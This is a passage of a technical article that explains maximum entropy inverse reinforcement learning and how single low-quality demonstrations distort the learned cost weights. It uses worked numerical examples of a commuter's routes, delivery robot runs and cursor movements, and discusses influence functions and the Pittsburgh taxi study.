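# Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and its sensitivity to poor demonstrations

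## How a cost function is learned from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward, a number that scores each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the inverse problem for an agent that behaves optimally. They suggested that solving it could help machines learn skills from people who have them and help scientists find out what natural systems are optimising.

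Real people do not behave optimally. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method, MaxEnt IRL, that replaces optimality with the weaker assumption that people take a course of action exponentially less often the worse it is. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a later variant of the method as the most popular formulation in the field.

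People who do a task well often cannot state what they are optimising, which is the practical reason to learn a goal from demonstrations instead of writing it down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as their example. A driver balances speed against following distance, lane changes, pedestrians and the curb. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently assign weights to these factors.

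### Routes, features and weights

Choosing a route through a city is a simpler case, and it is close to the problem for which Ziebart and his co-authors built the method, modelling taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a commuter drives from home to the station each morning and has four routes to choose from.

| Route | Time (minutes) | Distance (km) |
|---|---|---|
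| Motorway | 20 | 20 |
| Ring road | 25 | 20 |
| High street | 30 | 10 |
| Riverside | 30 | 10 |

One morning's drive is a trajectory: a sequence of states (the stretches of road) and actions (the turns at each junction). A trajectory from which a learning program, the learner, tries to infer the goal is a demonstration. Time and distance are cost features, measured quantities of a trajectory of which less is better. Write f(ξ) for the list of cost features of a trajectory ξ. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator's cost is a weighted sum of them:

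cost(ξ) = w · f(ξ) = w₁ × minutes + w₂ × kilometres

The task is to learn the cost weights, w₁ and w₂. Their ratio determines how the commuter trades driving time against distance. If w₂ is half of w₁, the commuter will accept up to half a minute of extra driving to save a kilometre. Much of the literature uses rewards instead of costs, which are the same quantities with the sign reversed.

The weighted sum is restrictive because a commuter may care about something nobody measured. Abbeel and Ng bound the harm this does to their own method. If the true reward differs from a weighted sum by at most some amount in every state, the loss in performance is at most proportional to that amount.

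### Why many cost functions fit the same behaviour

Suppose the commuter takes the motorway every morning. Compared with the high street, it saves ten minutes and adds ten kilometres, so an observer can conclude only that avoiding a kilometre is worth no more than a minute to her. A trade-off of 0.1 minutes per kilometre fits her choices, and so does 0.9. Multiplying the weights on time and distance by a thousand doesn't change how the routes rank. Setting both weights to zero also fits her choices, because every route is then equally good.

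Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list this ambiguity among the field's primary challenges and attribute it to having only a few recorded trajectories to narrow down a huge space of possible rewards. Gleave and Toyer separate harmless differences, such as the overall scale of the weights, which never alter the best behaviour, from differences that do alter it, though perhaps only in situations missing from the demonstrations. For example, cost functions with trade-offs of 0.1 and 0.9 agree on every past morning, but if the city opens a new road that takes 25 minutes over 12 kilometres, a driver with a trade-off of 0.1 stays on the motorway and a driver with a trade-off of 0.9 switches.

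Imperfect behaviour makes the problem worse because it may not be optimal under any useful weights. Suppose that over ten mornings the commuter takes the motorway four times, the ring road twice and the high street four times. The ring road covers the same distance as the motorway but takes five minutes longer, so no positive weight on time can make it the best choice. All ten drives are optimal only if the weights on distance and time are both zero, which is useless because every route is then equally good.

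### Matching average features

Abbeel and Ng avoided the ambiguity by looking for behaviour with the same average features as the demonstrations, without trying to identify the true weights. This condition is called feature matching. The commuter's ten mornings average 25 minutes and 16 kilometres, so any way of driving with those averages satisfies it.

The justification takes one line. Let π be the learned behaviour and ξ₁, …, ξ_N the demonstrations. If the average features agree, then for every w

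E_π[w · f(ξ)] = w · E_π[f(ξ)] = w · (1/N) Σ f(ξᵢ) = (1/N) Σ w · f(ξᵢ)

The left end is the average cost of the learned behaviour and the right end is the average cost of the demonstrations. Because the cost is linear, the weights can be factored out of the average, so the equality holds for any weights. The learner can therefore do exactly as well as the demonstrator, on average, without ever finding the true cost function. Abbeel and Ng prove that an approximate match also works. If the learner's average features are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its performance is also within ε of the demonstrator's, provided the weights are suitably bounded.

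Their algorithm alternates between two steps. First, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy (a rule for choosing actions) found so far by the widest margin. Then it computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a tiny lead. A suitable random mixture of the collected policies then comes close to the expert's averages.

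This guarantee applies to the *average* of the demonstrations, good and bad together, so a learner that matches a mediocre average is mediocre by the demonstrators' own standards. It also doesn't determine a single behaviour. The commuter's averages of 25 minutes and 16 kilometres require 40% of drives to take the motorway, 20% the ring road, and 40% either the high street or the riverside. They don't determine how to split that last 40%, because the two roads have identical features. A real city has many more routes, so the range of matching distributions is enormous.

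### From maximum entropy to the Boltzmann model

MaxEnt IRL settles the choice with a principle that Ziebart and his co-authors took from E. T. Jaynes's work of 1957 on statistical mechanics. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(P) = − Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ)

Entropy is largest when all trajectories are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. The principle of maximum entropy is to pick, among all distributions consistent with what is known, the one with the greatest entropy. Any other choice would build in a preference that the data don't support. Gleave and Toyer also summarise a more practical justification, which is that the maximum entropy distribution minimises the expected prediction error (measured as log loss) if an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data.

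Applied to the commuter, the principle gives the high street and the riverside road a probability of 20% each, even though she never drove along the river. This happens because the learner uses only the averages, and the two roads have the same time and distance.

The exponential form now falls out of the constraints. To maximise H(P) while the average features equal the demonstrated average f̄ and the probabilities sum to one, attach a multiplier to each constraint (w for the features, μ for the sum):

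H(P) − w · (Σ P(ξ) f(ξ) − f̄) − μ (Σ P(ξ) − 1)

Set the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) to zero. That gives −log P(ξ) − 1 − w · f(ξ) − μ = 0, and after rearranging,

P(ξ) = exp(−w · f(ξ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w), the sum of exp(−w · f(ξ)) over all possible trajectories, makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the Boltzmann model: a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of minus its cost. The multipliers that enforced feature matching have turned into the cost weights. So the exponential is no separate guess about human psychology. Anyone who accepts feature matching and maximum entropy has already accepted it. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar derivation that also covers actions with random outcomes, for which they regard the 2008 argument as heuristic.

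For the commuter, the solution is w₁ ≈ 0.139 per minute and w₂ ≈ 0.069 per kilometre. Five extra minutes halve a route's probability, and so do ten extra kilometres. The motorway has a probability of 40% and the other three routes 20% each, which reproduces the averages of 25 minutes and 16 kilometres. The learned trade-off is half a minute per kilometre, whereas the earlier reasoning gave only a range.

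The overall size of the weights, which made no difference when the commuter was a perfect optimiser, now represents how consistently she chooses. Doubling both weights keeps the trade-off the same but raises the probability that she takes the motorway from 40% to about 57%. Some researchers write this scale as a separate number, the inverse temperature β, so that P(ξ) is proportional to exp(−β × cost). A low β means the demonstrator chooses nearly at random.

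The learner starts with initial weights and adjusts them repeatedly. At each step it computes the average features of routes under the Boltzmann model and compares them with the averages in the demonstrations. If the model's drives take longer on average than the commuter's, the learner raises the weight on time, and lowers it if they take less time. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) show that this is equivalent to choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. They also show that the problem is convex when outcomes are deterministic, so any local optimum is also a global one. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with the length of the trip, so the algorithm sums over road segments instead of listing every route, working backwards from the destination and then forwards from the start.

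Maximum entropy IRL applies the exponential to whole trajectories, unlike earlier models that applied one to each action. In the 2008 paper's example, three equally good paths join two points, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The action-by-action model gives the third path a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. The trajectory model gives each path a third, because paths with equal cost have equal probability.

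All this assumes that the same turn always leads to the same road. When outcomes are random, maximising the entropy of whole trajectories also rewards randomness in the environment, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy". This creates a bias towards risky actions. The causal version in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) counts only the randomness in each action given what the demonstrator has seen so far, and it reduces to the formula above when outcomes are certain. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies this principle to very large populations of interacting agents.

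### Noise, outliers and other aims

The Boltzmann model gives every trajectory some probability, even a bad one. Gleave and Toyer consider this a main advantage for modelling people, because the learner can treat a poor action as a random mistake instead of looking for a goal that would make it optimal. In an extended abstract also titled *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey described the method as more robust to noise than maximum margin planning, which looks for weights that make the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than all alternatives.

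Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning handled mildly noisy demonstrations well in an experiment with a simulated helicopter. In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues took a controller that hovers optimally, added noise to its actions and recorded five flights of 100 time steps each. They learned a cost function from these flights and computed the best controller for it. When scored on the true cost, this controller did at least as well as the noisy flights. The controller from maximum margin planning did badly, because no cost function made the demonstrated averages optimal. But all five flights came from one competent controller with added noise, and poor demonstrations can be much worse.

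A low-quality outlier is a demonstration far worse than the rest on at least one cost feature. If the commuter misses her exit one morning, circles the city and arrives after 90 minutes, that drive is an outlier. A drive on the ring road is not an outlier, because it takes only five minutes longer than the motorway. It is ordinary noise, which occurs when a person is half awake or has misjudged the traffic, and such demonstrations fall close to the good ones.

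A demonstrator may also choose a slower route because he has different aims. A neighbour who finds fuel expensive may take the high street every day, which takes 30 minutes instead of the motorway's 20 but saves ten kilometres. By his own weights, this may be the best route. His demonstrations reflect a different trade-off, competently pursued, whereas the 90-minute drive hardly reflects anyone's trade-off. An observer cannot always distinguish the two cases from the features alone. A 90-minute drive could also be a detour to drop off a friend, which neither time nor distance records.

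Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) observe in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* that demonstrations vary in quality, partly because human movement is imprecise and partly because human reasoning has limits. One can use MaxEnt IRL to fit the weights to these noisy demonstrations and then optimise the learned cost more thoroughly than any human did, but this works only if the learned trade-offs are right. In their view, the Boltzmann model makes the method "particularly sensitive to low quality outlier demonstrations", which often do not reflect the trade-offs that good demonstrators make.

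Ziebart was also the first author of the 2008 paper, which presented maximum entropy as a principled way to handle noisy and imperfect behaviour. The 2022 paper promotes a rival method, and the remark appears in its review of earlier work without a derivation. Still, the two positions are compatible, because a model can give every bad demonstration some probability and yet let a single one change the weights a lot.

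## How one poor demonstration changes the learned trade-offs

MaxEnt IRL changes its weights to accommodate a very bad demonstration, even though such a demonstration is almost impossible under the Boltzmann model. It chooses the weights that make the full set of demonstrations most probable, and one near-impossible demonstration greatly lowers that probability unless the weights change. The likelihood function determines how far the weights move and in which direction.

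### The likelihood and its gradient

The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability that the model gives to all the demonstrations together under those weights. Its logarithm, averaged over the N demonstrations, is easier to work with. Substituting the formula for P(ξ) gives

L(w) = (1/N) Σ log P(ξᵢ) = −w · f̄ − log Z(w)

where f̄ is again the average of the demonstrations' features. The term −w · f̄ is highest when the weights make the demonstrations cheap. The term −log Z(w) stops the learner from making everything cheap, because Z(w) grows as trajectories become cheaper. If trajectories vary continuously, as a robot's do, Z(w) is an integral instead of a sum, which is how the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes it.

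The learner climbs this function by following its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each weight. The slope of −w · f̄ is simply −f̄. For log Z(w), the chain rule gives

∂ log Z(w) / ∂w_k = (1/Z(w)) Σ −f_k(ξ) exp(−w · f(ξ)) = −E_w[f_k]

where E_w[f_k] is the average of feature k under the model with weights w. Together,

∇L(w) = E_w[f] − f̄

The step-by-step adjustment described earlier follows this gradient and stops when the two averages are equal. In papers that work with rewards, such as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), the same two terms appear in the reverse order.

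The second derivative of the log-likelihood is minus the covariance matrix of the features under the model, so the log-likelihood is concave, as *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also notes. It therefore has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck, and when a bad demonstration changes the learned weights, it does so by changing which weights fit the demonstrations best.

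Since f̄ is an average, the gradient splits into one term for each demonstration:

∇L(w) = (1/N) Σ (E_w[f] − f(ξᵢ))

Each term is one demonstration's contribution to the weight update. The factor 1/N is the same for every demonstration, but the difference in brackets is unbounded unless the features are bounded. A demonstration ten times as far from the model's average as another contributes ten times as much.

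The average E_w[f] weights each trajectory by its probability under the model, so a near-impossible trajectory adds almost nothing to it. But the average f̄ weights every demonstration equally, however improbable it is under the model.

The demonstrations enter the calculation only through their average feature counts, f̄. Nine excellent demonstrations and one terrible one therefore produce the same weights and the same final likelihood as ten mediocre ones with the same average. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018) uses this property of exponential models to propose replacing the ordinary mean with one that resists outliers.

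### Ten runs of a delivery robot

A small example with made-up numbers shows the size of the effect. An operator steers a delivery robot across a warehouse, and the learner records the time of each run in minutes and its energy use in watt-hours. To keep the algebra simple, suppose that every combination of non-negative time t and energy e is possible. (Real robots cannot arrive in no time.) Then

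Z(w) = ∫∫ exp(−w₁t − w₂e) dt de = 1/(w₁w₂)

The model's average time is 1/w₁ and its average energy is 1/w₂, so feature matching sets each weight to 1 divided by the demonstrated average of its feature.

In each of nine runs, the robot takes 1 minute and uses 2 watt-hours. The weights learned from these runs are 1 per minute and 0.5 per watt-hour, so saving a minute is worth 2 watt-hours. On the tenth run, the operator answers a phone call and leaves the robot standing for 20 minutes with its motor off. That run takes 21 minutes and still uses 2 watt-hours. The average time rises to (9 × 1 + 21) / 10 = 3 minutes, and the average energy stays at 2 watt-hours. The weight on time falls to 0.33 while the weight on energy stays at 0.5, so saving a minute is worth 0.67 watt-hours.

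The learner selects the new weights because they give the demonstrations a higher log-likelihood than the old weights do. Time t and energy e are continuous, so the table gives the logarithm of a probability density, log w₁ + log w₂ − w₁t − w₂e.

| Runs | Weights (1, 0.5) | Weights (0.33, 0.5) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good runs together | −24.2 | −28.1 | −3.9 |
| The idle run | −22.7 | −9.8 | +12.9 |

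Under the original weights, the idle run alone lowers the log-likelihood almost as much as the nine good runs combined. The new weights make the idle run about 400,000 times more probable and the nine good runs, taken together, about 50 times less probable, so the likelihood of all ten runs is much higher.

The weight on time stops falling when the upward and downward pulls on it balance. At the new weights, the model's average time is 3 minutes, so each good run pulls the weight up by (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2. The nine good runs together pull it up by 1.8, and the single idle run cancels this by pulling it down by (21 − 3)/10 = 1.8.

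The fitted model describes both kinds of run poorly. It assigns about 51% probability to times between 2 and 20 minutes, which the operator never produced, and only about 1 in 1,100 to times of 21 minutes or more, although one run in ten took that long. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, describe this as a general result of maximising likelihood with a model too simple for its data. Such a model spreads out to cover all the data and puts much of its probability where there are none. Here the model has only one number to describe all the times, so it can't represent both a cluster at 1 minute and a stray run at 21.

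A more flexible cost function, such as a neural network, could represent both. Gleave and Toyer show that the gradient then has the same form, with the derivatives of the learned reward in place of the fixed features. A demonstration's influence no longer has to grow in proportion to its distance. But a sufficiently flexible cost function could make a different mistake and fit the idle run by assigning a low cost specifically to 21-minute runs.

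The idle run also becomes harder to spot once the learner has fitted it. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh and Iyengar, 2019) flags a trajectory as a possible anomaly if it has a low reward under the learned reward function. The idle run's reward is 20 lower than a good run's under the original weights, but only 6.7 lower under the weights it helped to set. Oh and Iyengar say that their Bayesian version tolerates a small portion of anomalies in the training data, but in the plain method an outlier shrinks the reward gap that would be used to detect it.

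### From wrong weights to a wrong choice

The robot now gets a map of a new warehouse with two routes. Route A takes 2 minutes and uses 2 watt-hours. Route B takes 1 minute and uses 3.5 watt-hours. The planner chooses the route with the lower weighted total of time and energy. With the weights from the nine good runs, the total is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 for A and 1 × 1 + 3.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 for B, so it chooses B. With the weights from all ten runs, the total is 1.67 for A and 2.08 for B, so it chooses A. Under the weights from the good runs, A's total is about 9% higher than B's.

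A delay much shorter than the 20-minute phone call would also stop the planner from choosing Route B. That route saves one minute but uses 1.5 more watt-hours, so the planner takes it only if a minute is worth more than 1.5 watt-hours. The learned value of a minute falls below that once the tenth run takes longer than about 4.3 minutes.

Adding more good runs would reduce the error, but slowly. With 59 good runs and one idle run of 21 minutes, the two routes are tied, and with 60 good runs the planner chooses B again. A long enough interruption can always undo this. In a set of 100 runs, a single run of 201 minutes brings the average time back to 3 minutes, just as the 21-minute run did among ten.

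Collecting more data doesn't help if the share of bad runs stays the same. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) point out that if the features are bounded, the error in the measured averages shrinks predictably as the number of demonstrations grows, but this result covers only random sampling error. If one run in ten always takes 21 minutes, a million runs will still average 3 minutes, and the larger sample only makes that estimate more precise.

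The same paper mentions a modification that allows for uncertainty in the averages by penalising large weights. This doesn't correct for the outlier, because the penalty and the outlier both push the weights down. With a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights, the learner sets the model's averages to f̄ plus λ instead of f̄ when the weights are positive, as though every demonstration had been slightly worse. With λ = 1, the idle run still halves the value of a minute, from 1.5 watt-hours to 0.75.

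A single bad run can do even more damage in an online version of MaxEnt IRL. The learner in *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* receives demonstrations in small batches and takes one gradient step after each batch. If the idle run arrives in a batch by itself, its effect on the slope isn't divided by ten. Starting from a weight of 1, the slope for the time weight is 1 − 21 = −20, so a step of 0.05 times the slope reduces the weight to zero.

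### A formula for small changes

For a small amount of contamination there is a general formula that works with any set of features. Suppose a share ε of the demonstrations consists of an outlier with features f_out. The demonstrated average then moves from f̄ to f̄ + ε(f_out − f̄), and the weights must change until the model's average has moved by the same amount. Let C be the covariance matrix of the features under the model. A small change Δw in the weights moves the model's average by −C Δw, so

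Δw ≈ −C⁻¹ ε (f_out − f̄)

The change in the weights is minus the inverse covariance of the features, times the contamination, times the outlier's deviation from the average. This is a case of the influence function, a standard statistical tool for estimating how a fitted model changes when one data point gets slightly more weight. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) applies the general version to machine learning and traces it to work by Cook and Weisberg in 1982.

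A poor demonstration changes the learned weights most when the good demonstrations are consistent, because the change is scaled by the inverse of the feature covariance C. If the good runs hardly vary in time, the fitted model has a small variance for time, and dividing by it turns a modest deviation into a large change in the weight on time. When features are correlated, C also has nonzero off-diagonal entries, so an outlier in time alone can change the weight on energy.

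The formula is accurate for a mild outlier but overestimates the effect of the idle run threefold. If the tenth run had taken 1.5 minutes, the formula would give a change of −0.05 in the weight on time, and the true change would be −0.048. For the idle run, the variance of time under the original weights is 1, the contamination is 0.1 and the deviation is 20, so the formula gives a change of −2, while the true change is −0.67. A change of −2 would take the weight from 1 to −1, and a negative weight makes longer runs ever more probable, so the probabilities couldn't add up to one.

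By contrast, the formula underestimates the effect of removing the idle run. Starting from the weights fitted to all ten runs, it gives an increase of 0.2 in the weight on time, while the true increase is 0.67. This second error matters more in practice, because a person checking a dataset starts with a fit that already includes any bad runs. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) reports that influence functions systematically underestimate the effect of highly influential data points. The formula does rank the idle run first in the robot example, but *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) gives a linear regression in which the formula picks the wrong point as the most influential.

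Both errors occur because the formula treats the curvature of the likelihood as fixed. In MaxEnt IRL, the curvature is the covariance of the features, which depends on the weights. The variance of time is 1 under the original weights and 9 under the contaminated ones, so dividing by 1 exaggerates the change and dividing by 9 understates it.

A common repair is to take one step of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the new problem. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) does this for models that rank competitors by their wins, because adding or dropping a match changes the curvature. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) reports that a Newton step is much more accurate than the plain formula. In the robot example, one step barely helps, giving an increase of 0.22 instead of 0.2, because the curvature changes only as the weights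 move. Repeating the step does work, taking the weight from 0.33 to 0.56, 0.80, 0.96 and then 0.998. These repeated steps more or less refit the model, which is the only safe way to measure the effect of a large outlier.

### Changes of scale and changes of trade-off

A bad demonstration doesn't always change what the planner does. Suppose that on the tenth run the operator had driven the robot in circles instead of leaving it idle, so that it took 21 minutes and used 42 watt-hours. The averages would be 3 minutes and 6 watt-hours, and the weights would be 0.33 and 0.17. Both weights would be a third of what they were, so a minute would still be worth 2 watt-hours and the planner would still choose route B.

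| Tenth run | Time, energy | Learned weights | Value of a minute (Wh) | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1, 0.5 | 2 | B |
| Robot left idle | 21, 2 | 0.33, 0.5 | 0.67 | A |
| Driven in circles | 21, 42 | 0.33, 0.17 | 2 | B |
| Half idle, half circling | 21, 22 | 0.33, 0.25 | 1.33 | A |
| Brake left on | 1, 42 | 1, 0.17 | 6 | B |

The run in circles is the worst of the four, since it is at least as bad as each of the others on both features, but it is the only one that leaves the trade-off unchanged. It changes only the overall scale of the weights, or equivalently the inverse temperature. The fitted model therefore represents an operator who has the same preferences as before but is worse at acting on them. If routes A and B were the only options, the model would now give B a probability of 52% instead of 56%.

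The scale matters if a robot samples its behaviour from the fitted model. The robot will then drive as erratically as the average demonstration, so the run in circles does harm. The scale doesn't matter for a planner that computes the lowest-cost trajectory, because that trajectory depends only on the ratios between the weights. In their 2022 paper, Ziebart and colleagues used the learned cost to plan in this second way.

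The influence formula shows which outliers change only the scale of the weights. Shrinking all the weights by a small fraction δ moves the model's average features by δCw, so average behaviour moves in the direction Cw when a demonstrator becomes slightly more random. A small amount of contamination leaves the trade-off unchanged if f_out − f̄ points in the same direction. Each entry of Cw is the covariance between one feature and the total cost. In the robot example, Cw is (1, 2). The run in circles deviates from the average by (20, 40), which is a multiple of Cw, so a small amount of it changes only the scale. The idle run deviates by (20, 0), so it changes the trade-off as well.

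A poor demonstration does little harm to the learned trade-off if its feature values deviate in the direction that the model predicts for poor behaviour. There is only one such direction, whether there are two features or ten, so with ten features an outlier caused by a specific mishap is unlikely to lie exactly along it. For example, a phone call adds only to the time taken, and a jammed brake adds only to the energy used.

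This qualifies the claim in the 2022 paper that MaxEnt IRL is particularly sensitive to low-quality outliers. The paper illustrates the claim with a diagram of two cost features, in which a cluster of good demonstrations lies near the Pareto frontier, the curve of behaviours that cannot improve on one feature without getting worse on the other. Adding either of two clusters of poor demonstrations moves the learned behaviour along the frontier, which changes the trade-off between the features. An equally poor cluster in the direction Cw would, to a first approximation, have left the learned behaviour where it was, so an outlier's effect depends on its direction as well as on how poor it is.

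It also limits what adjusting the inverse temperature can achieve, since this changes only the scale. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a case with two actions in which the expert's behaviour remains suboptimal by a constant amount under the learned reward, even when the learner assigns each demonstrator a fixed temperature according to skill.

### When the features have limits

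The robot's time could be arbitrarily long, but in many problems the features have a maximum, which limits the influence of any one demonstration. In *G-Exponential Families through Probability Coordinates*, Cojocea (2026) proves that a single observation has bounded influence on the maximum likelihood estimate in a family of models where each observation enters through a bounded quantity, roughly its percentile in a reference distribution. If time were measured this way, idle runs of 21 and 210 minutes would have almost the same influence on the estimate. However, the learned cost would also treat them as almost the same, which may be undesirable for a delivery robot.

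A limit on the features doesn't necessarily make the effect small. Suppose the commuter's 90-minute, 60-kilometre detour joins her ten ordinary drives as an eleventh demonstration. The averages rise from 25 minutes and 16 kilometres to 30.9 minutes and 20 kilometres. None of the four routes takes longer than 30 minutes, so no mixture of them can match an average of 30.9, and the learner would keep lowering the weight on time forever. Getting an answer requires adding the detour to the list of possible drives.

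Adding the detour to the demonstrations lowers the weight on time from 0.139 to 0.031 per minute and the weight on distance from 0.069 to −0.024 per kilometre. Because the distance weight is now negative, a planner using these weights would choose the longer of two equally fast roads.

This happens because changing the weight on one feature also changes the model's average for the other. The learner has to greatly lower the weight on time to make the detour probable enough. If the weight on distance were zero, the model that matched the average time would average about 18.8 kilometres, but the demonstrations average 20. The learner has to make distance attractive to close the gap. Nothing in the commuter's behaviour suggests that she enjoys driving further, and ten of her eleven drives still support the original trade-off of half a minute per kilometre.

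### Why squared features make it worse

In linear-quadratic control, a standard way of steering a moving system, the motion follows linear equations and the cost is a weighted sum of squared quantities such as position error, speed and acceleration. Squaring makes the best controller easy to compute. It also penalises one large error more than several small ones, which is often what an engineer wants. But it also gives outliers more influence on an average over demonstrations.

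Take a single deviation x with cost wx². The Boltzmann model gives x a probability proportional to exp(−wx²), which is a bell curve with variance 1/(2w). Matching the average of x² therefore gives

w = 1 / (2 × average of x²)

Suppose nine demonstrations deviate by 1 and a tenth deviates by 10. The average squared deviation rises from 1 to 10.9, so the weight falls by a factor of 10.9. If the cost were proportional to the deviation's size instead of its square, the average would rise from 1 to 1.9 and the weight would fall by a factor of only 1.9.

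The influence function for a normal distribution has the same pattern. As *Crossing the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Boundary* (2025) sets out, an observation's influence on the estimated mean grows in proportion to its distance from the mean, and its influence on the estimated variance grows with the square of that distance. The weight on a squared feature is half the reciprocal of a variance, so an observation's influence on that weight also grows with the square of the distance. If the delivery robot's time feature had been a squared error, an error only 4.6 times the usual size would have produced a value 21 times the usual one.

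The cursor-pointing task in the 2022 paper by Ziebart and colleagues has features of this type. People moved a computer cursor to a target while the researchers recorded its position 100 times a second. The features are the squared position relative to the target, the squared velocity and the squared acceleration, each summed over the movement. A person who hesitates for half a second 200 pixels from the target adds 50 × 200² = 2,000,000 to the position feature, while the same hesitation at 20 pixels adds 20,000.

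Slow movements also raise the summed squared position while lowering the summed squared velocity. If a cursor covers a distance D at constant speed in T time steps, the position sum is about D²T/3 and the velocity sum is D²/T. A movement that takes ten times as long therefore has ten times the position sum and a tenth of the velocity sum. If one demonstration in ten is that slow and the others are alike, the average position sum rises by 90% and the average velocity sum falls by 9%. To match both averages, the learner has to give distance from the target less weight relative to speed, and a planner with those weights moves the cursor more slowly. This fits Ziebart and colleagues' finding that when they deleted the slowest demonstrations from the training data, the behaviour learned by MaxEnt IRL improved most sharply with the first deletions.

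## Keeping the Boltzmann model and cleaning the data

The simplest response to a poor demonstration is to delete it and leave MaxEnt IRL as it is. One argument for leaving the method alone is that Ziebart and his co-authors designed it for imperfect behaviour. Margin methods, by contrast, treat the demonstration as clearly better than every alternative, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues add that a demonstrator may look suboptimal only because she knows something the learner doesn't, such as a road closure. They also object to the action-by-action Boltzmann model, because its likelihood can have several local maxima and a search can stop at the wrong one.

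The guarantee that MaxEnt IRL does as well as the average demonstration still holds when there is an outlier, but it is less useful. Under the weights from the delivery robot's nine good runs, a good run has a cost of 2 and the idle run has a cost of 22, so the ten runs average 4. Behaviour sampled from the model fitted to all ten also averages 4, twice the cost of a good run. The guarantee doesn't apply to a planner that picks the lowest-cost route under the learned weights, because that planner doesn't reproduce the demonstrated averages.

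### The taxi study

The main early evidence for the method comes from taxi drivers. For their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. The researchers matched the data to a map with over 300,000 road segments and split it into about 13,000 trips. They described each route by 22 features, which measure the miles on each type of road and count the turns of each type.

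They trained each model on 20% of the usable trips, roughly 1,850, and tested it on the other 7,403. The model had to predict the route of each test trip from its start and destination. They measured the average share of the distance that the predicted and actual routes had in common, and the share of trips on which the two routes matched for at least 90% of the distance.

| Method | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
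|---|---|---|
| Fastest route at expected speeds | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-by-action model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-by-action model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% |

MaxEnt IRL came first on both measures, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant. It beat the best rival by only about one and two percentage points. When they later added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion, they reached 82.6% and 61.0%.

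However, the researchers had first discarded roughly 30% of the trips for being too short (fewer than ten road segments), too cyclic or too noisy. They did this before dividing the trips into training and test sets, so every method was trained and tested only on filtered trips. The paper has no comparison that includes the discarded trips, so it supports using MaxEnt IRL on cleaned data but can't show how well the method copes with poor demonstrations.

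The 30% is also not an estimate of contamination, because a short trip may be competent and a noisy one may reflect a bad satellite signal. The cyclic trips come closest to the commuter's 90-minute drive around the city, but the paper doesn't give their number. A taxi driver going in circles may also be looking for passengers, in which case he has no destination and the model doesn't apply.

To save computation, the researchers also had the model spread its probability over a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" instead of all possible paths. This limited cycles and the role of strange routes. It fits well with the filter, since a very roundabout trip in the training data could have caused the same trouble as the commuter's detour.

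### Many teachers with slightly different aims

There is also a mathematical argument for averaging. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, consider a group of teachers who roughly agree on what matters. Teacher i has the reward weights

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ

where w* is the set of weights that the group shares and ηᵢ is that teacher's random deviation from it. Each teacher behaves optimally by his or her own weights, and the learner sees one trajectory from each.

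For instance, suppose ten people operate the delivery robot. Five are in a hurry, and their runs take 0.8 minutes and use 2.4 watt-hours. The other five try to save energy, and their runs take 1.2 minutes and use 1.6 watt-hours. The averages are 1 minute and 2 watt-hours, so MaxEnt IRL learns that a minute is worth 2 watt-hours, the same value it learned from the nine good runs. Deleting either group as outliers would have made the answer worse.

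Noothigattu and his co-authors argue in three steps. They first show that any method that matches the teachers' average features performs about as well as copying one teacher chosen at random. Their formula requires about 53,000 teachers to guarantee this for a single decision with two features, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, though fewer may be enough in practice.

They then show that the average teacher is nearly optimal under the shared weights if the deviations are small and very large ones are rare. The possible loss grows with the number of features and doesn't disappear as the number of teachers grows, because a mixture of slightly wrong policies is still slightly wrong.

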